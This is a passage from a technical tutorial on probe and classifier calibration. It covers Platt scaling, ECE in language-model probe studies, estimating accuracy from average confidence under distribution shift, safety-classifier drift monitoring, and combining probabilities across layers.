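The third is more surprising, because Platt scaling doesn't use θ at all. Suppose the true curve is Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, instead of the sigmoid. Φ(m + sZ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below m + sZ. If Z is also standard normal and independent, the difference between the two random terms has variance 1 + s². Averaging over Z therefore gives

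average of Φ(m + sZ) = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

Averaging over the noise has the same effect as dividing the logit by a constant, which Platt scaling can learn from labelled data. This is exact when the normal cumulative distribution function Φ converts logits to probabilities. It is approximately true for the sigmoid, which is nearly the same curve after stretching, and the constant is then about √(1 + 0.39s²), where s is the standard deviation of the noise.

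In the previous section's example with 2,000 cases and 100 dimensions, k was 0.78 and s was 0.42, so the formula gives A = 0.78/√(1 + 0.39 × 0.42²) ≈ 0.75. A score of 0.9, whose logit is about 2.2, then becomes σ(0.75 × 2.2) ≈ 0.84, which matches the true rate calculated by averaging in that section.

The theorem about Platt scaling says where the method ends up with unlimited labels, and an experiment shows how far away it is with a few hundred. Li and Sur took real features from six datasets, including sentence embeddings and images processed by a neural network. They simulated the labels, and they gave angular calibration the true angle because their estimate of it was unstable on real features. These are the averages over the six datasets:

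| Method | ECE with 100 held-out labels | ECE with 500 held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.056 |

The average ECE was 0.141 without correction and 0.023 with angular calibration. The second figure is a best case, because it relies on the true angle, which nobody knows in practice. The comparison also favours Platt scaling over isotonic regression, because the simulated labels followed a sigmoid. Still, the results suggest that a few hundred labels are enough to remove most of the miscalibration when the labelled cases come from the right population.

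### Four language models and 500 medical questions

The most detailed test of recalibration on probes is the medical study by Mishra and colleagues, from September 2026. It used 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer appeared in the four styles described earlier, for a total of 4,000 statements. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the answers in the different styles.

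The probes take the hidden states of four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters as input. The researchers trained the probes on textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100, which gave 200 test statements per style. On held-out textbook statements, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 and averaged 0.78. On the other three styles, it averaged 0.68.

To test recalibration, they split the held-out textbook set in half. One half, apparently 100 statements, served to fit Platt scaling and isotonic regression, and the other half served to test them. They ran "the same protocol" for all four styles and computed ECE with ten equal-width bins:

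| Style | Raw | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Informal post | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling reduced the ECE by 60% on average, but brought it below 0.05, the usual limit for a well-calibrated classifier, in only one of the 16 combinations of model and style. Mishra and colleagues conclude that recalibration is necessary but not sufficient.

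For the textbook style, that conclusion is too pessimistic. With 100 test cases and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an average ECE of about 0.10 if its scores are evenly spread, and about 0.07 if they fill only four bins around 0.25 and 0.75. The observed 0.086 is within that range, so the test shows no clear sign of remaining miscalibration, though with so few cases it could have missed a moderate amount. The single combination that passed, at 0.048, may have done so by chance.

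The other styles, however, have an ECE of 0.135 to 0.166 after Platt scaling. This is well above what chance would produce, so probably much of it is real miscalibration.

Mishra and colleagues don't make clear whether they fitted new corrections for each style of statement or applied the ones fitted to textbook statements everywhere, but their results suggest the latter. Isotonic regression was almost as good as Platt scaling on textbook statements and fell behind only on the other styles, where its ECE was up to 0.318. They suggest that it did worse because it overfitted the small sample, but overfitting should have hurt it in every style. On Li and Sur's six datasets, isotonic regression fitted to 100 new labels from the target population never had an ECE above 0.111.

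The pattern makes sense if the textbook corrections were used throughout. The highest probability that isotonic regression assigns can easily be 1, because the few highest-scoring cases in a small sample may all be positive. When a new style pushes most of the scores to the top of the scale, all of those statements get a probability near 1, whether they are right or wrong. Platt scaling had shrunk the scores towards the middle, which makes the overconfidence less severe.

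The natural remedy is to collect labels in each style the probe will be used on. Training on a mixture of styles also helps with discrimination. It raised the AUROC on the three other styles by 0.06 on average and lowered it on textbook statements by at most 0.03, but the study doesn't report how it affected calibration.

Changing the dataset hurt the probes' performance more than changing the style. On MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the AUROC of the same probes fell to 0.56. If the scores in each class follow normal curves of equal width, a calibrated classifier with that AUROC gives nearly every statement a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A perfect correction would therefore make the probe's probabilities accurate, but they would barely distinguish the two classes.

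### Why some probes have a much lower ECE

Other researchers report far lower ECEs for probes and do not mention recalibration. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained linear probes to distinguish human writing from machine-generated text and found ECEs between 0.000 and 0.010. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, built probes that predict whether a language model can answer a search query from memory, and found ECEs between 0.034 and 0.052. *Regime-Conditional Verification*, which the next section covers, gives ECEs of 0.011 to 0.014.

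Most of the difference probably comes from how hard the tasks are. If every score were rounded to 0 or 1, the classifier would always be certain, and its ECE would equal its error rate. A very overconfident probe therefore has a low ECE if it is rarely wrong.

| Task of the probe | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting machine-generated text | not reported (AUROC 1.00) | 0.000–0.010 |
| Search queries, small model trained on its own attempts | 2.7% | 0.045 |
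| Search queries, small model trained on a larger model's searches | 4.9% | 0.034 |
| Search queries, large model | 6.3% | 0.041 |
| Search queries, small model without extra training | 10.4% | 0.052 |
| Medical statements, textbook style | 30% | 0.22 |
| Medical statements, other styles | 39% | 0.31 |

The medical figures are raw ECEs on all 200 held-out statements per style, which is why they are a little lower than those from the half-sized test set. They are about three quarters of the error rate or slightly more, so these probes behave almost as if they output only 0 and 1. In the second row, the ECE is higher than the error rate, and rounding all of that probe's scores to 0 or 1 would have lowered the ECE from 0.045 to 0.027.

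The text-detection result provides little evidence about how well calibrated probes are when their predictions are uncertain, because Quaremba and colleagues measured calibration only on the easiest of their four benchmarks, where the probes separated the two classes almost perfectly. They report no ECE for the hardest task, detecting text whose style a model had changed, where the AUROC was about 0.90.

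Their experiment shows that having few examples per dimension needn't ruin calibration. They compressed each layer's hidden state to 100 numbers and trained on 1,500 texts. One version averaged separate probes for each layer, with 15 examples per dimension. The other used a single probe for all 32 layers, with fewer than 0.5 examples per dimension. The single probe had a slightly lower ECE on all four datasets. A probe can memorize its training labels here without harming calibration, because extreme probabilities are correct when the classes really are separable.

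The base rate may explain part of the search result. Liu and colleagues found that the small models seldom had reliable knowledge of what they were searching for. If a model nearly always lacks this knowledge, a probe that always gives a low score can be both accurate and calibrated. The paper reports neither the base rate nor the number of labels, so it's hard to say how much the probes achieved beyond that.

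Another experiment gives some reason to doubt the probe's calibration. When one of the trained small models answered from memory the 5% of queries with the highest probe scores, its score on a question-answering benchmark fell by 4.8 points. When it answered 10% from memory, its score fell by 15 points. Even the highest probe scores may have been low, in which case the probe could still be calibrated. Alternatively, the probe may have been overconfident at the top, which would barely raise the ECE, since errors in 5% of cases can add at most 0.05.

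A probe's architecture seems to affect its calibration less than the task does. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, linear probes were better calibrated than small neural networks, which overfitted. The search probes were also small neural networks, with three hidden layers, but their ECE was low. They may have had more labels or an easier task, which would explain the difference.

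None of these studies varied difficulty, the number of labels and the match between training and test data separately. In the medical study, however, the mismatch in style raised ECE by about 0.065 after Platt scaling, while in Li and Sur's experiment, going from 500 labels to 100 raised it by about 0.024. For a probe on a difficult task, 100 labels from the test population would probably improve calibration more than 500 from a different population.

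### Probes against the model's own answers

Calibration is also relevant to an older puzzle about probes. Around 2022, researchers noticed that a probe sometimes classified a false statement as false even though the language model, when asked, answered that it was true. Some took this as a sign that models "know" the truth and say something else.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for a less dramatic explanation. They compared linear probes with direct questions to two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

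| Dataset | Asking the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The researchers then sorted the disagreements between probe and model by how confident each was. If the models were outputting answers that contradicted what they had encoded as true, the probe should often have been confidently right when the model was confidently wrong. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Far more often, one of the two had low confidence. In calibration plots for GPT-J, the probes were close to the diagonal on all three datasets, while the model's own answers were reasonably close only on SciQ. The researchers attribute much of the probes' advantage to this better calibration.

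The probes had learned from many labelled examples, while the models had answered without any. Training GPT2-XL on the same kind of labelled questions made asking it directly more accurate than probing the original model, by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. The probe stayed ahead on BoolQ by 1.7 points.

The comparison would have been fairer with Platt scaling applied to the model's answers. An accuracy of 50.4% could mean that GPT-J's probabilities carried no information about which claims in CREAK were true, or that they favoured "true" or "false" regardless of the claim. In the second case, adjusting B, the offset in Platt scaling, might have made up much of the difference.

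The same caveat applies to newer comparisons. *Future Confidence Distillation* compared the uncorrected confidence that models stated in words with probes trained on their hidden states using labels. The probes' ECE was 0.17 to 0.20 lower for factual and logical questions. For mathematics, it was only 0.01 lower before the model had worked out an answer and 0.06 lower afterwards.

Researchers sometimes describe a score as calibrated when they have shown only that it correlates with accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked a model each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict how often it would be right. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate, which they call "well-calibrated" information. This correlation shows that the score rises with accuracy, but it would be just as high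 if every score were half as large. The probe may therefore contain the information needed for a calibrated probability and still require a correction.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, recalibrate their probes before treating the output as the probability that a language model assigns to a statement. They then count how often this probability stays above a threshold once the model is given other statements it doesn't reject. Recalibration matters because the count depends on the actual values of the scores as well as their order. They also check whether the probabilities are consistent with one another, and find that typical adjustments of 0.015 to 0.062 would make them so. Consistency doesn't guarantee calibration, since a set of probabilities can obey all the laws of probability and still be far from the observed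 frequencies.

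## Averaging confidence over a batch

When a classifier is in use, true labels arrive late or never, so developers often estimate its accuracy by averaging its confidence over a batch, such as a day's requests. If 200 requests have an average confidence of 0.85, they expect about 170 correct predictions. This works if the classifier is calibrated on those requests, but they can't check calibration from the average alone.

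### When average confidence equals accuracy

Suppose 120 of the 200 requests have a confidence of 0.95 and the other 80 have 0.70. If confidence matches accuracy at both levels, 114 of the first group and 56 of the second are right, so the accuracy over the batch is 170/200, or 0.85. The average confidence is also 0.85, because it comes from the same calculation, (120 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.70) / 200.

In general, let P(correct | c) be the share of correct predictions among those with confidence c. Then

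accuracy = average of P(correct | c) = average of c

A classifier's accuracy over a population is the average of its accuracy at each confidence level, weighted by the share of cases at that level. If the classifier is confidence-calibrated, its accuracy at each level equals the confidence, so its overall accuracy equals its average confidence. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) stated this identity in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that, under calibration, the average confidence of a batch is an unbiased and consistent estimate of accuracy, which means that it is right on average and converges to the true value as the batch grows. The calibration has to hold for the population the batch comes from, not just for the labelled data.

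If a classifier is only approximately calibrated, its average confidence only approximates its accuracy. The difference is never larger than the confidence version of ECE, because ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps at each confidence level, while gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the average. The safety classifier with 100 labelled requests had an average confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.75. The difference, 0.06, equals its ECE because the classifier was overconfident at both confidence levels.

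### The sampling error of one batch

With perfect calibration, 170 is still only the expected number of correct labels. If the predictions are independent, each one is like a coin that comes up "correct" with probability c, and the batch's accuracy varies around the average confidence with a standard deviation of

√(Σ c(1−c)) / n

For a calibrated classifier, the accuracy of a batch of 200 independent cases at confidence 0.85 has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 0.025. About 95% of such batches will have an accuracy between about 0.80 and 0.90. The standard deviation is about 0.05 for 50 cases and about 0.011 for 1,000.

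Kivimäki and colleagues calculated the exact distribution instead of using a normal approximation. They tested it on simulated calibrated scores, with 10,000 trials for each of several batch sizes from 100 to 500. Their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The intervals may contain it less often on real batches, because similar requests tend to be right or wrong together. If the 200 requests were 20 messages that a program sent ten times each, the standard deviation would be 0.08.

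Developers may care more about the classifier's long-run accuracy on this kind of traffic than about its accuracy on one batch. If the classifier is calibrated, average confidence estimates long-run accuracy more precisely than labels for the same cases do. In the batch with confidences of 0.95 and 0.70, the standard error is 0.009 for average confidence and 0.025 for accuracy measured from labels. Average confidence has the smaller standard error because confidences vary less from case to case than correctness, which is always 0 or 1. But a bias of 0.06 in average confidence, like the safety classifier's, is larger than either standard error, and a bigger batch won't reduce it.

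### A matching average without calibration

A classifier's average confidence over a batch can equal its accuracy even when the classifier is poorly calibrated. Suppose a probe makes half its predictions with confidence 0.95 and half with 0.65, and is right 80% of the time in both halves. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.80. A developer who labelled the batch and compared the two numbers would find a perfect match, even though the probe's confidence is 0.15 too high in the first half and 0.15 too low in the second.

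The errors in confidence matter when someone uses the individual scores. If a company trusts the high-confidence half of the predictions and sends the other half to human reviewers, it will expect 5% of the trusted predictions to be wrong, but 20% will be. The reviewers will find errors in 20% of their half instead of the expected 35%.

The match between average confidence and accuracy is also fragile, because it depends on the mix of scores. If 80% of next week's predictions have a confidence of 0.95, the average rises to 0.89 while accuracy stays at 0.80. Past agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the two will agree on a different batch.

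### The same scores are compatible with any accuracy

Checking whether average confidence matches accuracy requires labels. If a classifier makes 200 predictions, each with confidence 0.85, any number of them could be correct. The scores would be the same in every case, and so would any statistic computed from them, such as their average, spread or entropy. Confidence without labels therefore can't establish calibration. A high average shows only that the classifier's outputs are extreme, and multiplying a probe's weights and bias by ten would raise the average without changing any predicted label.

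Besides scores, developers usually have labelled past data and the new inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that these aren't enough to determine accuracy on the new population either. Suppose we know the old population perfectly, labels included, and how common each input is in the new one. Let r(x) be the share of positives among new cases with features x. We can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new population if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible r.

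Anyone who knows r can calculate the accuracy. To prove the converse, suppose that two candidates, r and r′, both fit everything the developer can observe but differ on some inputs that actually occur. Take a classifier that outputs "negative" wherever r is larger than r′ and "positive" wherever r is smaller. Its error rate is higher under r than under r′ by the average of |r(x) − r′(x)| over the new cases, which is more than zero. No method can determine which error rate is correct, because the developer's observations fit both candidates.

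Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two common assumptions. Under label shift, the shares of positives and negatives change, but each class looks the same as before. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the share of positives for any given input stays the same.

The difference can be large. Suppose a company labelled 1,000 requests last month and found that half were harmful. Its classifier gave high scores to 600 requests, 450 of them harmful, and low scores to 400, 50 of them harmful. If a high score counts as a prediction of "harmful", the classifier was 80% accurate. This month, 360 of 1,000 requests have high scores, and none of the requests are labelled.

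| Assumption | Harmful among the 360 high scores | Harmless among the 640 low scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 270 | 560 | 83% |
| Label shift | 90 | 630 | 72% |

The first row is based on last month's finding that 75% of requests with high scores and 12.5% of those with low scores were harmful. The second is based on harmful requests still getting high scores 90% of the time and harmless ones 30% of the time. At those rates, 360 high scores imply that only 100 requests are harmful.

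Suppose the classifier's two scores are 0.75 and 0.125, it was perfectly calibrated last month, and its average confidence this month is 0.83. A developer who reports 0.83 as this month's accuracy has chosen the first row, perhaps without noticing.

### What each estimation method assumes

Unlabeled data don't determine accuracy, so every method of estimating it from them has to add an assumption. For average confidence, the assumption is that the scores are still calibrated, or at least that their errors still cancel.

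Guillory and colleagues' method, difference of confidences, accounts for a classifier being overconfident by a constant amount. The safety classifier had an accuracy of 0.75 and an average confidence of 0.81 on labelled data. If its average confidence on a new batch is 0.77, a drop of 0.04, the method subtracts 0.04 from the old accuracy and estimates 0.71. In another version, a regression fitted on several labelled datasets converts the change in confidence into a change in accuracy. This version reduced the estimation error by 46% on natural shifts for image classifiers of the time.

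Difference of confidences estimates accuracy better than plain average confidence as long as the gap between confidence and accuracy keeps its direction and doesn't shrink by half or more. If the classifier's overconfidence falls from 0.06 to 0.05, average confidence is off by 0.05 and difference of confidences by only 0.01. Kivimäki and colleagues write that the method helps only if the gap grows, but that condition is too strict, since the gap shrinks in this example and the method still helps. If the overconfidence disappears, average confidence is right and difference of confidences is off by 0.06.

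Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, replaces the average with a count:

1. Measure accuracy on labelled data, say 75%.
2. Find the threshold t for which 75% of the labelled cases have a confidence above t.
3. Estimate accuracy on the new batch as the share of cases with a confidence above t.

Some predictions above the threshold are wrong and some below it are right. These two groups are the same size on the labelled data, and the method assumes they are also the same size on the new batch. For a binary classifier, the method uses only the order of the confidences, so it can work even when the classifier is severely overconfident, and temperature scaling doesn't change the result.

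In the 2022 experiments, the thresholded method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, compared with 5.8 for difference of confidences and 6.0 for average confidence, all after temperature scaling. Its errors rose to between 7 and 18 points when the new images showed object subtypes missing from the training data, but the other methods did worse.

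Those results are now mainly of historical interest and don't carry over to well-calibrated classifiers. Suppose such a classifier's confidences are evenly spread from 0.6 to 1, so its accuracy is 0.80 and its threshold is 0.68. On a harder batch, the confidences are evenly spread from 0.6 to only 0.8. If the classifier is still calibrated, its accuracy and average confidence are both 0.70, but only 60% of cases are above the threshold, so the thresholded estimate is too low. Kivimäki and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. Average confidence matched accuracy on average, while the thresholded estimate was too low and got worse as the shift grew.

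### From accuracy to missed cases

A safety team often needs more than accuracy, because missing a harmful request and blocking a harmless one have different consequences. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two kinds of error separately. Its method, confidence-based performance estimation, uses p, the predicted probability that a request is harmful, instead of the confidence. The sum of p over requests labelled "harmful" is the expected number that really are harmful, and the sum over those labelled "harmless" is the expected number of harmful requests the classifier missed.

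These results are for the 100 labelled requests from earlier sections, using the raw and Platt-scaled scores. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags.

| | Estimate from raw scores | Estimate after Platt scaling | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 33 | 32 | 32 |
| Harmless, flagged | 7 | 8 | 8 |
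| Harmful, missed | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| Harmless, passed | 48 | 43 | 43 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The close match after Platt scaling makes the correction look better than it is, because it was fitted on these same labels. Because the raw scores are miscalibrated, they undercount the 17 harmful requests that got through by five, though their estimate of precision is fairly good. Both estimates require the average p to be right within each predicted label. Confidence calibration doesn't guarantee this, since it can hold even when p is too low for every request.

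Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight tabular datasets, each with a shifted version, by drawing 1,000 samples of 500 cases. On unshifted data, the accuracy estimate was off by at most 0.4 percentage points on average. On shifted data, it was off by less than 4 points for six of the eight. The largest error, 31.6 points, was on ASSISTments, a dataset from an online tutoring platform, where true accuracy fell from 94% to 59% and calibration error rose from 0.3 to 31.9 points. Across the datasets, calibration error correlated at 0.96 with the error in estimated accuracy.

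If the shift is a covariate shift, developers can try to recalibrate for the new population before estimating. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues do this in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2025) by giving more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. According to Kivimäki's presentation *Confidence-based monitoring* (2025), this method gave the best estimates of all those tested on over 900 combinations of models and US census datasets. The method has no guarantee if the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or if the new data contain inputs that never occurred in the old data.

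In the most recent work, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (October 2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues fit a separate temperature, confidence difference or threshold for each predicted class. For a binary classifier, that means one for positive labels and one for negative. Their reason is that classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, so a single correction can fix the overall average while leaving both errors in place.

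Over three image classification tasks and 197 shifts, this reduced the average error of the thresholded method from 4.38 to 3.50 percentage points and that of difference of confidences from 10.40 to 9.76. Combining class-specific thresholds with class-specific temperatures reduced the error to 2.93. Li and colleagues say that accuracy on unlabelled data isn't identifiable in general, and they recommend labelling a small sample when the shift may be severe. This is good advice, because with a random sample of 100 labels, the measured accuracy is within about 0.10 of the true value in 95% of cases, whatever the shift. That would have been more than enough to reveal the failure on ASSISTments.

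### Separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts

Sandoval and Topcu (August 2026) applied the same idea to safety classifiers in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. They consider a company that uses an off-the-shelf classifier to label each exchange between a user and a language model "safe" or "unsafe", but whose written policy differs from what the classifier learned. They train probes on the classifier's hidden states to predict whether each verdict agrees with the company's policy.

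A wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation and a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something needlessly, so Sandoval and Topcu train a separate probe for each verdict and apply Platt scaling to each. If the estimated probability that a verdict is correct falls below 0.5, their system reverses it.

A shared correction can't be calibrated for both verdicts if the same raw score corresponds to a different accuracy for each. Suppose 90% of the cases with a certain score have "safe" verdicts, which are right 95% of the time, and 10% have "unsafe" verdicts, which are right 65% of the time. The best shared output is their overall accuracy, 0.92, which is 0.03 too low for the "safe" verdicts and 0.27 too high for the "unsafe" ones.

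The experiments covered three safety classifiers and two datasets. A language model applied the policy to produce the reference labels, which agreed with human labels in 92% to 93% of cases. On held-out data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.936 to 0.961 and an ECE of 0.011 to 0.014. The system improved agreement with the policy in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, with the largest gain, from 79% to 92%, for the Beaver classifier. It caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the classifiers had missed, but in three of the six combinations it also blocked more harmless ones.

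This is better evidence of calibration than the low ECEs of some other probes, because these probes' error rates, 5.5% to 8%, were several times their ECEs. The good calibration is probably due to the amount of labelled data. Sandoval and Topcu used 4,000 to 6,000 cases for recalibration alone, while Mishra and colleagues apparently had 100 for their medical probes.

Separate probes helped mainly by improving discrimination. A single shared probe with a single correction already had an ECE of 0.012 to 0.018, but its AUROC was only 0.893 to 0.939. Giving each separate probe its own correction made almost no difference.

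Sandoval and Topcu monitor the system without labels by applying the average-confidence identity separately to "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. If the scores are calibrated on current traffic, the average estimated probability of error among recent verdicts of each type equals the actual error rate for that type. For example, if 900 of 1,000 verdicts are "safe", with an average error estimate of 0.05, and 100 are "unsafe", with an average of 0.20, the estimate is 45 missed violations and 20 needless blocks, before any reversals.

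People most want such an estimate when traffic is changing, which is also when calibration is most likely to fail. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the identity "certifies the estimator within calibration, not through drift", where drift means any change in the traffic over time.

For each verdict, their alarm counts how often the estimated probability of being correct falls below 0.5 and how often it falls below 0.95. It goes off if either count stays above its usual rate, so it doesn't rely on the averages being accurate. In simulations that gradually mixed in a new kind of content, it went off in all 100 runs, when the new content made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A simpler monitor that compared the distribution of the classifier's own scores with past scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later, and gave no false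 alarms. The probes' advantage over this monitor is that developers can repair them.

An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but the company has to label new cases to find out how accurate the system now is. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, retraining the probes on at most 1,200 new labels restored performance to within 5 percentage points of the old standard, measured on another 300 labels. If the new content doesn't change the counts, no alarm prompts the company to label new cases. This happened twice when Sandoval and Topcu introduced several changes one after another, and they note that the absence of an alarm can't confirm that a change was harmless.

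### Two averaging mistakes in code

Software usually processes cases in batches, and programmers often compute the average confidence for each batch and then average the results. If the batches differ in size, this gives the wrong answer. A busy hour with 10,000 requests and an average confidence of 0.90, followed by a quiet hour with 100 requests and an average of 0.60, has an overall average of 0.897, but the mean of the two hourly averages is 0.75. The program should add up the confidences and the number of cases across all batches, and divide only at the end.

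Computing ECE for each batch and averaging the results is a worse mistake, because it inflates the error even when all batches are the same size. Suppose two batches each contain ten requests with p = 0.8. All ten requests in the first batch are harmful, as are six in the second. Each batch has an ECE of 0.20, so the average is 0.20. But across both batches, 16 of the 20 requests are harmful, which matches the predicted 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero.

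The average of the batch values can never be lower than the pooled value. For batch k and bin b, let D(k,b) be the actual number of positives minus the expected number, Σ(y − p). The ECE of a batch is the sum of |D(k,b)| over its bins, divided by the size of the batch. Averaging over batches, weighted by size, gives

average of the batch ECEs = (1/N) Σ_b Σ_k |D(k,b)| ≥ (1/N) Σ_b |Σ_k D(k,b)| = pooled ECE

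where N is the total number of cases. The middle step is the triangle inequality, which says that the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal only if, within each bin, no two batches have errors in opposite directions. The proof requires all batches to use the same bins, and it works for the confidence version of ECE too.

For a perfectly calibrated classifier, all the measured calibration errors are due to chance and differ in direction from batch to batch, so averaging the ECE by batch inflates it about tenfold in the following example. With ten bins and evenly spread scores, the formula from the section on measurement gives an average ECE of 0.31 × √(10/32), or about 0.17, for a batch of 32. For 100 such batches pooled together, it gives 0.31 × √(10/3,200), or about 0.017. Averaging over more batches makes the result more stable but leaves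 it at about 0.17.

To compute ECE over several batches, a program can keep three running totals for each bin (the number of cases, the sum of predicted probabilities and the number of positives) and calculate ECE once at the end. The Brier score and log loss are plain averages over cases, so their batch values can be averaged with each batch weighted by its size. AUROC must be computed from all the scores together, because averaging it by batch leaves out every pair whose positive and negative cases are in different batches.

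## Combining scores across layers and tokens

A language model with 32 layers offers 32 places to fit a probe, so one text can get 32 different probabilities. Most users want a single score. Suppose the probes at three layers give a text p = 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Developers have several ways to combine them, with quite different results:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 | 0.60 |
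| Average the logits | σ((2.20 + 0.41 − 0.85) / 3) | 0.64 |
| Add the logits | σ(2.20 + 0.41 − 0.85) | 0.85 |
| Take the maximum | max(0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.90 |
| Average the confidences | (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 | 0.73 |
| Use the best layer | p at the layer that did best on labelled data | 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3 |
| Train a second classifier | σ(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + a₃z₃ + b) | depends on the fitted weights |

### The mean of the confidences and the confidence of the mean

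Applying max(p, 1−p) at each layer before averaging gives a mean confidence, which is not a probability of the positive class. Programmers can easily do this by accident. If one layer outputs 0.9 and another 0.1, both have a confidence of 0.9, so the mean confidence is 0.9 even though the layers favour opposite labels equally strongly. Averaging the probabilities first gives a combined score of 0.5, which also has a confidence of 0.5 and so reflects the disagreement.

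The mean of the layers' confidences is never lower than the confidence of their mean probabilities, as Wu and Gales (2021) show in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* A layer's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it favours, so it can't give a higher probability to the combined label. In the binary case, only the layers that disagree with the combined label add to the gap. Each adds (2c − 1)/n, where c is its confidence and n is the number of layers. In the table, the layer at 0.3 disagrees with a confidence of 0.7, so it adds 0.4/3, or about 0.13, which is the difference between 0.73 and 0.60.

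If each layer's probe is calibrated, its average confidence over a batch equals its expected accuracy, by the identity in the previous section. Averaging these confidences across layers therefore gives the average expected accuracy of the single-layer probes, not the accuracy of their combination.

For example, suppose three calibrated probes always output 0.8 or 0.2 on data with equally many positives and negatives. Each is right 80% of the time, and the mean confidence over layers and cases is 0.8 whether or not the probes make the same errors. A majority vote is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%, of cases if the probes make their errors independently, but in only 80% if they always make the same errors.

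Weak layers also lower the mean confidence. Suppose the probes at 12 early layers are 55% accurate and those at the other 20 are 85% accurate. The mean confidence across all 32 layers is then 0.74, even if the developer uses only a late layer.

### Why averaging calibrated probabilities gives underconfidence

Averaging the probabilities before computing the confidence avoids that mistake, but the result usually isn't calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two scores, each either 0.25 or 0.75, where all four pairs are equally common.

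| Score 1 | Score 2 | Share positive | Average p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Each score is perfectly calibrated on its own. For instance, when score 1 is 0.25, half the cases are never positive and the other half are positive 50% of the time, so 25% are positive overall. But when the average of the two scores is 0.25, no case is positive, and when it is 0.75, every case is. Two scores that agree are stronger evidence than either alone, and averaging them doesn't reflect this.

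The average is right 75% of the time if we break ties at 0.5 with a coin toss, but its mean confidence is only 0.625.

The same thing happens whenever calibrated scores differ. Let p̄ be the average over layers for one case, and V the variance of the layers' probabilities around it. Two identities hold for every case:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (p − y)² − V

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + V

The quantity p(1−p) is the squared error to expect if p is right. For a calibrated layer, it equals the actual squared error on average over the population. Substituting this into the first identity and subtracting the second gives

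actual squared error of p̄ = average of p̄(1 − p̄) − 2 × average V

p̄ is calibrated only if the last term is zero, which requires the layers to agree on the probability of each case. When they disagree, p̄ is underconfident, meaning that its squared error is lower than its probabilities imply, and the gap grows with the disagreement. In the example, the probabilities imply a squared error of 0.219, but the actual error is 0.156.

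Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, credits Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with finding that such averages are underconfident for binary outcomes. Krüger proves the relation with 2V for a large family of proper scores that includes the Brier score but not log loss. The proof requires only that each forecast's average score match what its own probabilities imply, which is a weaker condition than full calibration.

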